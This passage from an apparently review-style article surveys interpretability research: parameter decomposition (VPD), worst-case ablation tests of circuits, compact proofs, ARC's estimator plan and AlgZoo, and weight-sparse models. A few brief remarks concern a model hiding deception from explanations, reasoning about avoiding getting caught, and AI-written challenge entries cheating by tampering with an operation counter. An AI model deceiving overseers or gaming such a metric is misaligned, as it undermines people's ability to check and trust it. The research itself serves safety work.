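| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the output | 0.35 |
| VPD components (groups of subcomponents) | 0.32 |
| VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents before training | 0.01 |

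The score for whole subcomponents is lower than for their directions because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions. Two subcomponents with a similarity of 0.7 in both directions would score only 0.49. Even so, 0.28 is low for a method that is supposed to find the network's own parts. That average could mean that there is a stable core, with about a quarter of the subcomponents reappearing exactly and the rest unrelated, or that all of them matched only loosely.

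Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures, because neural networks are highly degenerate and may have many equally faithful decompositions, with no single correct one. This position is coherent, but it weakens the claim that any particular subcomponent is "really there". A researcher who found a subcomponent for deception in one run could not count on finding it in the next.

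Agreement between seeds doesn't prove faithfulness either. Transcoders trained on activations agree best, yet they split features as their dictionaries grow. A more direct check is to compare the decomposed network's hidden activations with the original's. End-to-end SAEs had matched the output but produced very different activations in later layers. VPD is also trained only on the output, but its average squared error on the hidden activations under random masks was 0.41, not much worse than the 0.33 of a version trained to match them. This suggests that VPD mostly computes the output the way the original network does, even if it divides that computation differently with each seed.

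### Six subcomponents or 150

The princess example shows how easily a plausible explanation can be incomplete. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents matter somewhere in a typical prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the ones behind this prediction. They kept the subcomponents fixed and adjusted only their importances, rewarding a high probability for "her" and penalising every importance above zero.

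Their first search ran the model with the importances themselves as masks. It kept six subcomponents, which form two paths:

- Two subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess". They feed a value subcomponent in the last attention layer, which passes the information that she is female to an output subcomponent at "lost".
- In the third MLP layer, one subcomponent detects that "lost" is a verb and another makes pronouns such as "her" more likely.

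Both paths are easy to believe. Removing the attention output subcomponent from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The verb detector uses context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is fully important on the first "like" and not at all important on the second.

The second search, which also tested random and worst-case masks, kept 150 subcomponents. The table compares the two sets with a third set for "his" after "The prince lost". The full model gives "his" a probability of 0.512 there.

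| Subcomponents kept | Everything else removed | Random amounts of the rest | Worst amounts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for "her" | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 for "her" | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 160 for "his" | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

On their own, the six subcomponents do better than the full model, but not when the rest of the network is restored in a damaging combination. Their better performance is itself a warning sign, because a faithful account of the model should also reproduce its uncertainty. Random masks were not enough to reveal the problem. When the researchers chose a set using random masks alone, it had 14 subcomponents and also fell below 0.0005 in the worst case.

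The larger set is incomplete too, since using it alone still lowers the probability from the original 0.586 to 0.443. The researchers traced its two strongest paths, which match the six almost exactly, but did not try to explain the other subcomponents. Comparing the sets for "her" and "his" gives some idea of what those others do. The two sets share 95 subcomponents at the same positions, including the path from the verb, but not the path that carries femaleness. When the researchers ran the princess prompt on the six subcomponents that suffice for "his", the model predicted "his". It may therefore treat male pronouns as the default and need specific information to override that default.

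The two princess sets differ in size partly because one search, which found six, penalised importance about 11 times as strongly as the other. In the bracket example, the penalties were much closer, but the search without worst-case masks kept 14 subcomponents and the search with them kept 158, so the masks probably account for most of the difference.

### Doubts about other published circuits

Researchers often look for circuits by finding a small set of parts that can produce a behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects any such search that doesn't test worst-case ablations, including a large fraction of published work. Some of these methods learn a mask and use it directly as the ablation, as the search that found six subcomponents did. Others replace the activations of the omitted parts with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. Both kinds of method test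 the omitted parts in only one state or a few.

Their best evidence comes from the bracket example, where they could compare two tests with an ablation of the full model. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents from the full model reduces the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so these parts clearly matter. The usual test, which removes them from the set of 158 and runs only what is left, would have led the researchers to dismiss them, because the probability stayed at about 1.000. With worst-case masks on the other subcomponents, the probability fell to 0.021.

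However, worst-case masks are designed to lower the probability, so one case in which a low probability was right doesn't show that their results are usually right. The broader claim also rests on a few prompts in one small model. Many published circuits consist of attention heads or neurons, which may behave differently from rank-one subcomponents.

A defender of small circuits could also object that the worst combinations never occur when the model runs normally. All its parts are then fully present, and the circuit only has to include those that produce the behaviour. This is a reasonable use of the word "circuit", as long as it doesn't imply that the other parts are irrelevant. The researchers also limited the search to subcomponents that already mattered somewhere in the prompt, so the damage could not come from combining thousands of inactive ones. Even without a deliberate search,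 the small circuit can perform less well when other parts are present. After "The lady lost", the six subcomponents give "her" a probability of 0.895 on their own, but only 0.275 with random amounts of everything else.

### VPD fails its own test under a longer search

VPD's decomposition also breaks under worst-case masks if the search for them runs long enough. The table shows the KL divergence between the original and masked models after searches of different lengths.

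| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the masked model typically gives the original's predictions a little under half their original probability. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability could not have a divergence above 10.8. By 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than that, because it gives very low probability to tokens the original model considers likely. Setting all the decomposed weights to zero gives a divergence of 67.2.

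These masks remove only what VPD has marked as unnecessary, so the importances can't all be right in the strict sense. The search chose the values of r to do as much damage as possible, but it had to use the same values for all 128 texts in the batch, so the damage is less likely to come from masks tuned to one unusual text. Some of it may still come from the search adding up otherwise harmless noise, which is why Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness. But they think a much more robust decomposition is possible, and they call their present search method relatively primitive.

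The test may also be too strict because it treats every subcomponent separately. Suppose two subcomponents belong to one mechanism and largely cancel on some input. Removing both would do no harm on that input, but the search can remove just one, so that they no longer cancel. Grouping subcomponents during training would prevent this, but VPD groups them only afterwards. Nobody knows how much of the divergence this explains.

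Another problem is that some subcomponents have unrelated roles, despite the frequency penalty. One of the six in the princess circuit responds to female names and words about women, but it also activates in other contexts, apparently including scientific ones. The label "femaleness" therefore describes only its role in this prompt. The edited emoticon subcomponent was much more specific, but the researchers had selected it for that reason.

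### A test on larger models

Cao and colleagues tested VPD independently in September 2026, alongside their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). They decomposed one matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. Each decomposition used an average of 32 components per token. They scored the components with intruder detection, the odd-one-out test that Bushnaq and colleagues also used.

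On Gemma, the language model found the intruder 20% of the time with VPD's components, which is no better than guessing, and 62% of the time with ASPD's. VPD's components were also poorly separated. On average, 44% of the tokens that activated either component in a pair activated both, compared with 3% for ASPD. ASPD also did clearly better on Qwen, the largest of the three models.

Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's lower scores to the distance between the matrix being decomposed and the model's output. VPD evaluates a component by its effect on the model's final predictions, so in a deep model the training signal has to pass back through many layers. ASPD instead trains the components on a local objective, which is to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. It also learns a set of activation features, as an SAE does, and each feature switches one weight component on or off. Adding the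 local objective to VPD improved its scores, which supports this explanation, but they remained below ASPD's.

The result is evidence against VPD being ready for large models, but it is weaker evidence about whether VPD's parts are real where training succeeds. Applying VPD to a new model usually requires a lot of tuning, and Cao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. They counted a component as active whenever its importance was above zero. Bushnaq and colleagues' subcomponents had also scored badly by that standard and did well only with a cutoff of 0.1.

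ASPD's better scores don't show that its components are more faithful either. It doesn't require that the parts add up to the original weights or that any combination of inactive parts can be removed, because Cao and colleagues found that adding these objectives had mixed or negative effects. Those requirements rule out a lookup table. ASPD may have produced clearer parts because it uses more information about the activations, or because its looser constraints allow parts that aren't in the network. Cao and colleagues point out that the weights alone allow many decompositions, which is true for both methods. Using activation features to choose among those decompositions again raises the question of whether the features are real.

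### No agreed measure of simplicity

If several decompositions reproduce a model equally well, the natural choice is the simplest. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes three ways to measure this:

- Parsimony counts the things an explanation mentions.
- Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down.
- Complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

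These measures can give different rankings. A table of the first thousand square numbers takes thousands of bits to write out, but a one-line program can generate it. Parsimony also counts a whole network as one part, just as it counts a single rank-one matrix, so parameter decomposition needs a separate rule about how simple each part must be.

VPD combines these ideas. Its importance penalty roughly counts parts, its frequency penalty can be loosely justified in terms of bits, and its rank-one rule limits the size of each part. Bushnaq and colleagues call these proxies and say they have no principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. The penalties also don't depend on whether two subcomponents interact in a simple or a very complicated way.

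*Evaluating Explanations* also recommends explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity. This would rule out many carelessly invented explanations, but two very different decompositions could still both meet the standard. To choose between them, researchers would need to agree on a measure of simplicity or find a test for which the two decompositions predict different results. An ablation not used in training could be such a test, as the bracket example was for the two ways of testing a circuit.

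## What to do with the part of a network that has no structure

A short description of a network leaves something out, however researchers measure simplicity. Trained weights make many small contributions that follow no pattern anyone can find. Each has little effect, but together they are a problem for all three approaches. A proof must put a bound on their total effect, a decomposition must classify them as necessary or unnecessary, and ARC's estimators depend on an assumption about them.

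Superposition is one source of this noise. Two random directions in a space of 2,500 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√2,500, or 0.02. Suppose a layer reads a feature of strength 1 while 100 other features of the same strength are present, and each of them adds 0.02 or −0.02 to the reading. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about √100 × 0.02 = 0.2, so the layer can still read the feature. If all 100 errors were positive, they would add up to 100 × 0.02 = 2, twice the strength of the feature, but with random signs the chance of this is about 1 in 10³⁰.

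At worst, n errors of size e add up to n·e, but they typically add up to about √n·e. The worst case is therefore √n times the typical one, and this gap can multiply from layer to layer. If each layer makes a worst-case limit ten times too loose, the limit is 1,000 times too loose after three layers.

### Proofs have to allow for the worst case

A compact proof can't rely on errors cancelling unless it shows that they do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* measures the effect of this in a Max-of-K model, whose table of attention scores (the query-key table) is the product of four matrices. The researchers removed the one or two strongest rank-one pieces from each matrix, and what remained looked like noise. They then had to bound how much the product of these four leftovers could vary within a row of the table.

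Multiplying out the unstructured parts gives the exact answer, but the shorter proofs are meant to avoid that computation. The table shows the alternatives for one model.

| Method | Limit on the variation within a row |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the leftovers and measure | 1.85 (exact) |
| Best method that avoids the full product | 5.67 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
| Largest singular value of each matrix | 43 |
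| Cheaper version of the best method | 97 |
| Sum of squared entries of each matrix | 2,732 |

In the same units, the attention score rises by about 7 for each step up in the number attended to. The real variation is about a quarter of a step, so it hardly affects which number the model attends to. A limit of 43 allows an error of six steps. A limit of 2,732 is about six times the difference between the scores for 0 and 63, so it doesn't rule out anything. The method that gives 97 instead of 5.67 also lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 67.5% to 31.6%.

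In the slides *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross shows the four noisy matrices next to the figure of 1.85 with the comment "How???", and asks whether we even want an explanation of the noise. This is a good question, because the cancellation may have no explanation shorter than the matrices themselves. The researchers suspect that this is common in neural networks. If they are right, understanding the model better would not shorten this part of the proof. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case, which is ARC's approach.

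### An adversary can line up the noise

Parameter decomposition has a similar problem, because a search for the worst masks can remove the errors of one sign and keep the others. Suppose the 100 errors of 0.02 come from circuits that the model isn't using on this input. If the search removes the 50 or so circuits with negative errors, the total error rises from about 0.2 to about 1, as large as the feature itself.

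This is why Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, and why their tests use the same masks for a whole batch of texts. If the signs of the errors vary at random from text to text, the best mask for 128 texts shifts the reading in one direction by only about 0.07 on average, compared with 1 for a mask chosen for a single text. A real flaw, such as two subcomponents that cancel each other, does similar damage on every text, so the search can still find it. But VPD fails even this test when the search is long enough, so someone still has to decide how much robustness to demand.

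Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer. They suggest asking which ablations people are likely to perform, and on which texts. For example, someone might remove the subcomponents that matter for biology to erase a model's knowledge of the subject. That choice is very unlikely to make the noise line up on an unrelated text, such as a recipe. If it did, the model would behave strangely on that recipe but not on most other texts. The unused circuits contribute slightly to the output, so an account that omits them is only "mostly mechanistically faithful", but it is much shorter.

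This is a sensible standard for editing, where researchers choose the ablations. It is less reassuring for predicting what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs, because an unusual input could also align the errors, and an attacker might search for one that does.

### Treating the unexplained part as random

ARC treats whatever an explanation leaves out as random. In one of its examples, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs instead of 50%, because only ten of the bits matter. If each of the 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were a separate coin toss, a gap of one percentage point would be practically impossible, so it would need an explanation. With ten relevant bits, there are only 1,024 separate cases, of which about 502 give 1. Coin tosses would typically give 512, plus or minus 16, so a shortfall of ten is within the normal range of chance.

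The explanation should therefore name the ten bits but leave the 49% for the estimator to find, because ARC regards that figure as part of the circuit's unexplainable randomness. Surprise accounting gives the same answer, since specifying how many cases give 1 adds about ten bits to the explanation but removes only about 0.3 bits of the remaining surprise.

The leftovers in the Max-of-K model provide a simple test of this default. The size of a matrix can be measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sizes of the four leftovers multiply to 1,932, and the sizes alone guarantee only that the product of the matrices is no larger than this. If the matrices were random and independent, each of the three multiplications would reduce the expected size by a factor of √32, because the model has 32 dimensions, giving an estimate of about 11. The true size is about 12, so the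 default works very well here. A proof still can't use the estimate, because nothing guarantees that the matrices behave like random ones.

Treating the unexplained part of a network as random by default is harder to justify in general, because training can coordinate many small effects so that they add up instead of cancelling. ARC's position is also hard to refute. If an estimator does worse than sampling even when given an explanation, ARC concludes that the explanation missed some structure. The default is more convincing if most of the fine detail in trained networks behaves like noise.

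### Interference weights in a tiny language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined this detail at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights on English text and code, and replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder. They then multiplied the matrices together to find the strength of every direct connection between the model's tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs. This gave 331 million connections, which they call virtual weights.

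All these connections pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, so training can't strengthen a useful connection without changing others. The researchers call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

For example, the word ACETYLCHOLINE is split into several tokens, and the correct token after "IN" is "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

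The researchers measured two properties of each connection. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it. For a connection of strength w that directly raises one token's score, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activity of the connection's source and p is the probability the model gives the token. For example, with s = 1, a connection of strength 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.00045. A connection of strength 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, so a strong connection can matter far less than a weak one. The second property, helpfulness, is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the connection. It is negative if the connection does harm.

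The connection to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN", which raise the scores of "T" and "E". Strong connections can mislead, but for a latent that responds to Chinese text, the strongest ones were also useful. In a sample of 1,111 connections, all the most effective ones were helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

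The researchers then removed connections, starting with the least effective.

| Connections kept | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.07 |

Most connections are therefore dispensable, but 15% of them is still about 50 million, or 17 times the number of weights in the original model. Keeping only 1% made the model perform much worse.

In a random sample of 7,765 connections, almost half (47.6%) were helpful on average, mostly by tiny amounts. The most helpful 2.4% of the sample accounted for 90% of the total benefit. The combined benefit of the other helpful connections was only about 30% larger than the total harm from the harmful ones. So most of the connections look roughly like noise with a slight useful bias, which gives some support to ARC's default. But these figures come from removing one connection at a time, and removing many together could have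 a different effect. Also, 2.4% of all the connections is about 8 million, which is too many for anyone to read.

Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of scoring connections would help much. They think researchers need a better set of parts, with most of the connections between them unnecessary. They expect the parts found by parameter decomposition to have similar interference, because those parts also communicate through the residual stream. A strong connection between two VPD subcomponents may therefore have no effect when the network processes real text.

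### Training models with few weights

Another option is to train networks that have less room for interference. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has fewer errors to add up, which makes the worst case much less extreme. With 1,000 small errors, the worst-case total is about 32 times the typical one, compared with only twice for four errors.

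The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

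Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a high average indicates a nested list. A long list dilutes the average, so the researchers reasoned that the model should wrongly close a long nested list with a single bracket. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because it predicted a failure the researchers had not seen.

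However, freezing the rest of the model at its average tests the circuit in only one setting, a weakness Bushnaq and colleagues had found in other circuit searches. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, which found that these small circuits can be unfaithful to what the model computes. Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

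A bigger obstacle is that such models are extremely inefficient to train and run, so Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. With the same number of nonzero weights, larger models were more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, reports that this is still difficult.

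Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model to imitate an existing ordinary one, with learned maps between the two models' activations at each layer. Early results were promising, but the sparse model is a replacement, like a transcoder, and may not compute its outputs the way the original does.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked whether single weights in sparse models have a describable role across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted".

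A rule passed only if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applied would not narrow down where the weight matters.

A reported 12–31% of a sparse transformer's weights have a single short description. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed for each of three versions of the test. The strictest version required a weight to pass reliably on ten new samples of text.

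| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the text used to write the rules, 12% of Pythia's weights seemed to have a clear role, but almost none passed the strictest test, which shows why the new text matters. The gap between sparse and ordinary models is convincing, but the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

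Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no description that passed the strictest test. Some have effects too small to measure reliably, so there may be nothing to explain. But about three quarters of the weights with the largest effects also had no description that passed.

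## Can explanations be found for large trained networks?

ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, including the behaviour of a network with trillions of weights. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. An explanation would be of little use if finding it took a million times as much computing power as training.

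In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers the first bet very likely to succeed but gives the second less than even odds. He argues for the second by analogy with the history of mathematics, in which people have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Training discovers much more complicated patterns by gradient descent, so perhaps gradient descent can find their explanations too. But mathematical explanations have often come long after the discovery, and a developer would need explanations of a network's patterns by the end of training.

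Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals: finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, doing so for models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. If the project fails, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months of his August 2026 post.

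### Explaining a network while it trains

The matching sampling principle is only the claim that a suitable explanation exists. ARC also has a "train and explain" version, which covers finding one. Training here is an algorithm that turns a random seed into a set of weights. The seed determines the starting weights and the random choice of training data at each step. ARC conjectures that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, which takes the same seed and produces an explanation in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. With this explanation, the estimator must do at least as well as sampling, on average over seeds and contexts.

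If finding the explanation takes as much computation as training the network, developers need twice as much computation in total. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers it small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. But a fixed multiple could also be 50, which few developers would accept. Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that the explaining algorithm exists, so somebody still has to invent it.

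ARC wants to watch training because the finished weights may not be enough to find an explanation. Most cryptographers believe you can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a network's weights were as hard to read as such a program, analysing them after training would not reveal the network's algorithm. An observer could avoid this problem by recording each piece of structure as training adds it.

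Training can also select networks that score well by chance. Suppose an algorithm generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That average will typically be almost five standard deviations above the mean for random networks, even if no pattern in the weights accounts for it. An explaining algorithm with access to the selection process can record what happened, but the estimator has to use that record without checking it. ARC accepts this because checking such claims would require letting the estimator run longer by a factor equal to the number of weights, which would be impractical.

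*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, June 2026) describes a plan based on these ideas. ARC would monitor training to detect structure as it enters the weights, convert that structure into advice for an estimator, and then train the model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

ARC has working estimators for some random networks but has made much less progress on the first two steps. In June 2026, ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. According to the account, good toy examples would be a huge win, and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

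Describing real inputs is also unfinished, though a simple case shows why it might work. Suppose inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and we want to estimate their average ReLU knowing the variance but not the mean. Averaging the ReLU of T samples gives a squared error of about 0.34/T. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, then calculating the average ReLU from that estimate, gives about 0.25/T. The second method does better because it uses the known shape of the distribution. Nobody knows the shape of the distribution of prompts to a chatbot, so ARC would also have to learn a model of it.

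### Which facts need an explanation?

David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he doubted its plan, and he puts the chance that the full plan will work at about 0%. ARC recommends his series of posts on the plan's obstacles to readers who want to understand the objections.

His biggest worry is about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, so an explanation of the model has to include this as an unexplained fact. But if that is allowed, it might also be allowed to include, as an unexplained fact, that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. Such an explanation could miss deception, which would defeat its purpose.

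A search for ever deeper reasons has the opposite problem. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. The search could use all its compute deriving Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used, and never reach anything relevant to safety. In 2025, ARC hoped to design a score that would direct the search to the right facts, but it had no good plan for one.

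Matolcsi also notes that the explanation has to begin with pre-training, before anyone knows which behaviours will matter. If a developer only kept refining an old model, ARC might have to ask the developer to train a new one from scratch.

ARC's 2026 reply distinguishes more clearly between facts about the outside world, which can be taken as given, and everything the network computes from them, which needs an explanation. ARC also prefers the simplest facts that suffice. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

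ARC also now wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that captures all the learned structure. It no longer plans to limit what gets explained. The estimator would handle the remaining patternless detail by running for longer. To answer a very specific question, it might need some extra advice, about as long as the question.

This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, although according to the reply it makes the plan look much more ambitious. The answer also makes the plan easier to test, because a network that does a mathematical task on random numbers involves no facts about the outside world. If ARC can't explain such a network, the data can't be the reason. Matolcsi wrote that he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several such networks.

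### AlgZoo: from 10 parameters to 432

AlgZoo is ARC's collection of such networks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each performs one of four simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of activations h:

new h = ReLU(Wh + wx),

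where x is the latest number and W and w are learned weights. After the last number, another matrix turns h into a score for each position.

The smallest of these networks has two neurons and 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a perfect version with weights of 1 and −1, which in effect subtracts one number from the other. On the list (3, 5), the activations are (3, 0) after the first number. The second update computes −3 + 0 + 5 = 2 and 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, and the ReLU leaves (2, 0). The final matrix turns this into scores of 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

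The trained network does nearly the same but makes a mistake on about 1 in 13,000 lists. ARC showed that the difference between its two scores follows a separate linear formula in each of six regions. In four of them, the formula always gives the right answer. In the other two, it would do so only if two coefficients were equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. ARC used this to calculate the error rate in a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

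ARC also scored this explanation with surprise accounting. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights added 14 bits of surprise, checking the four easy regions added 4, and the two near-equalities added 22, for a total of 40. ARC calls an explanation complete when its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that standard.

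| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Almost 100% | Complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

Checking every region separately would have been too crude even for the 32-parameter network, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. This approach is hopeless for the 432-parameter network because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list.

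There, ARC looked for features instead. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others compute the largest number with a different one left out. These features are useful for this task because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. In the list (3, 9, 5), leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 5, while leaving out the 3 or the 5 gives 9. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima with 22 neurons and is 99% accurate.

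The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it must do something different. ARC described five of them this way, but most of the other 11 have denser connections. ARC also couldn't account for the errors in its approximations, so it has no good estimate of the network's accuracy. An ordinary interpretability paper might have presented the features as an explanation, but ARC's standard is more useful here because it shows how much is missing.

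ARC has made this network an open challenge. An estimate must, on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, be as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, since a single estimate could be right by luck. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* reports calculating the network's accuracy exactly, as 95.3019%, and finding that it errs only when two numbers of neighbouring rank are too close together. The code is private, and the calculated accuracy matches the sampled one exactly, which would be surprising unless both came from the same inputs. Even if the result is right, the challenge requires a method that uses less computation than sampling, or is more accurate, across many networks.

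In the same discussion, Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone and that no existing interpretability method could do it either. Another commenter suggested chess programs as a step between AlgZoo and language models. Christiano thought chess programs would avoid the problem of unknown inputs but would otherwise be as hard to explain as a language model. ARC expects to handle larger networks by using more computation, without accepting less detail. It is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training.

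### Weight decomposition on larger models

Researchers have tried parameter decomposition on much larger models, but with a more modest goal. The method only has to find a model's parts, and people can then study how those parts interact.

Christensen and Smith began with their toy model of induction, a two-layer transformer with 16 dimensions. Five of the six matrices they decomposed needed only one subcomponent each, but the sixth needed 11 because it has to copy the identity of any of 128 possible tokens.

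They then decomposed GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active. Suppressing one specific to "Woods" made "golf" much less likely, but the model still output "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf. For Bryant, they had to suppress a subcomponent on both his first and last names to get the largest effect.

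With so little text, the method can easily produce a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. Most of the model's weights are free to change, so the method can add a few pieces to the last layer that output "golf" directly. Christensen and Smith made this harder by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time, so that no added piece could rely on the others being there. VPD selects matrices at random for a similar purpose.

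The table shows how far weight decomposition has got since then.

| Work | Largest model, in parameters | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen and Smith | 124 million | Two sentences |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million | General text, all layers |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey | 85 million, without embeddings | Chosen kinds of text |
| Cao and colleagues | 8 billion | One matrix per model |
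| Sparse weight decomposition | 27 billion | Circuits for particular tasks |

Sparse weight decomposition, from August 2026, is an alternative that needs fewer resources. It writes each weight matrix as the product of two matrices made up mostly of zeros. This also gives a sum of rank-one pieces, but each piece reads and writes only a few numbers. In tests on single matrices, it reproduced the model as well as transcoders did while using less than 1% of their training data, and one version needs no data. After some fine-tuning, it can also replace every attention and MLP matrix in a model. The largest model tested was Qwen3.5-27B.

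This makes scale look like much less of an obstacle, but the method solves an easier problem. Its tests check whether a chosen set of pieces is sufficient and necessary for a task. VPD's standard is stricter, and the six-subcomponent princess circuit failed it.

Bushnaq and colleagues described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about" when they released VPD. Results since don't yet support that claim. Follow-up work has mostly reused their 67-million-parameter model or decomposed part of a larger one, and VPD did badly in Cao and colleagues' tests on larger models. Poor tuning may explain the bad results, but a method isn't ready until people can tune it for such models.

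The computing power required is another concern. If VPD's importance network stayed eight times as large as the language model, a model with 8 billion parameters would need an importance network with 64 billion, though a smaller one might be enough. Christensen and Smith found that letting the importance networks use context slowed training from 9 steps per second to 6 on texts of 1,024 tokens, even with efficient code.

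It is also unclear how well VPD separates mechanisms that are nearly always in use. A commenter worried that if reasoning about how to avoid getting caught drove a model's deception, that reasoning might be rare in pre-training but common after later training. One of the researchers replied that VPD can in theory separate two frequently used circuits, because doing so should lower its training loss, but they didn't know whether this would work in practice.

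### Handing the research to AI systems

Christiano writes that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work. In August 2026, ARC's researchers already used AI extensively, and ARC was looking for someone to lead an effort aimed at "automating ourselves as quickly as possible".

ARC's recent goals suit this well, because a program can score an estimate by its error and how much computation it took. When ARC launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, it said it now looked possible to make progress on some of its core problems by steadily improving such scores. It encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to see what the models could do. But it wasn't sure it could learn general lessons from entries written mostly by AI, and it warned that an entry could cheat by tampering with the tool that counts its operations.

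The work is also easy to divide, since one group can look for an estimator for transformers while another studies a different architecture. But results can be scored only after someone has defined the problem, and ARC still has no definition of "mechanistic" and no settled form for its advice. Christiano expects AI systems to be weaker at this kind of conceptual work. He also thinks that even when AI systems become very capable, people may struggle to understand their solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to trust and use them.

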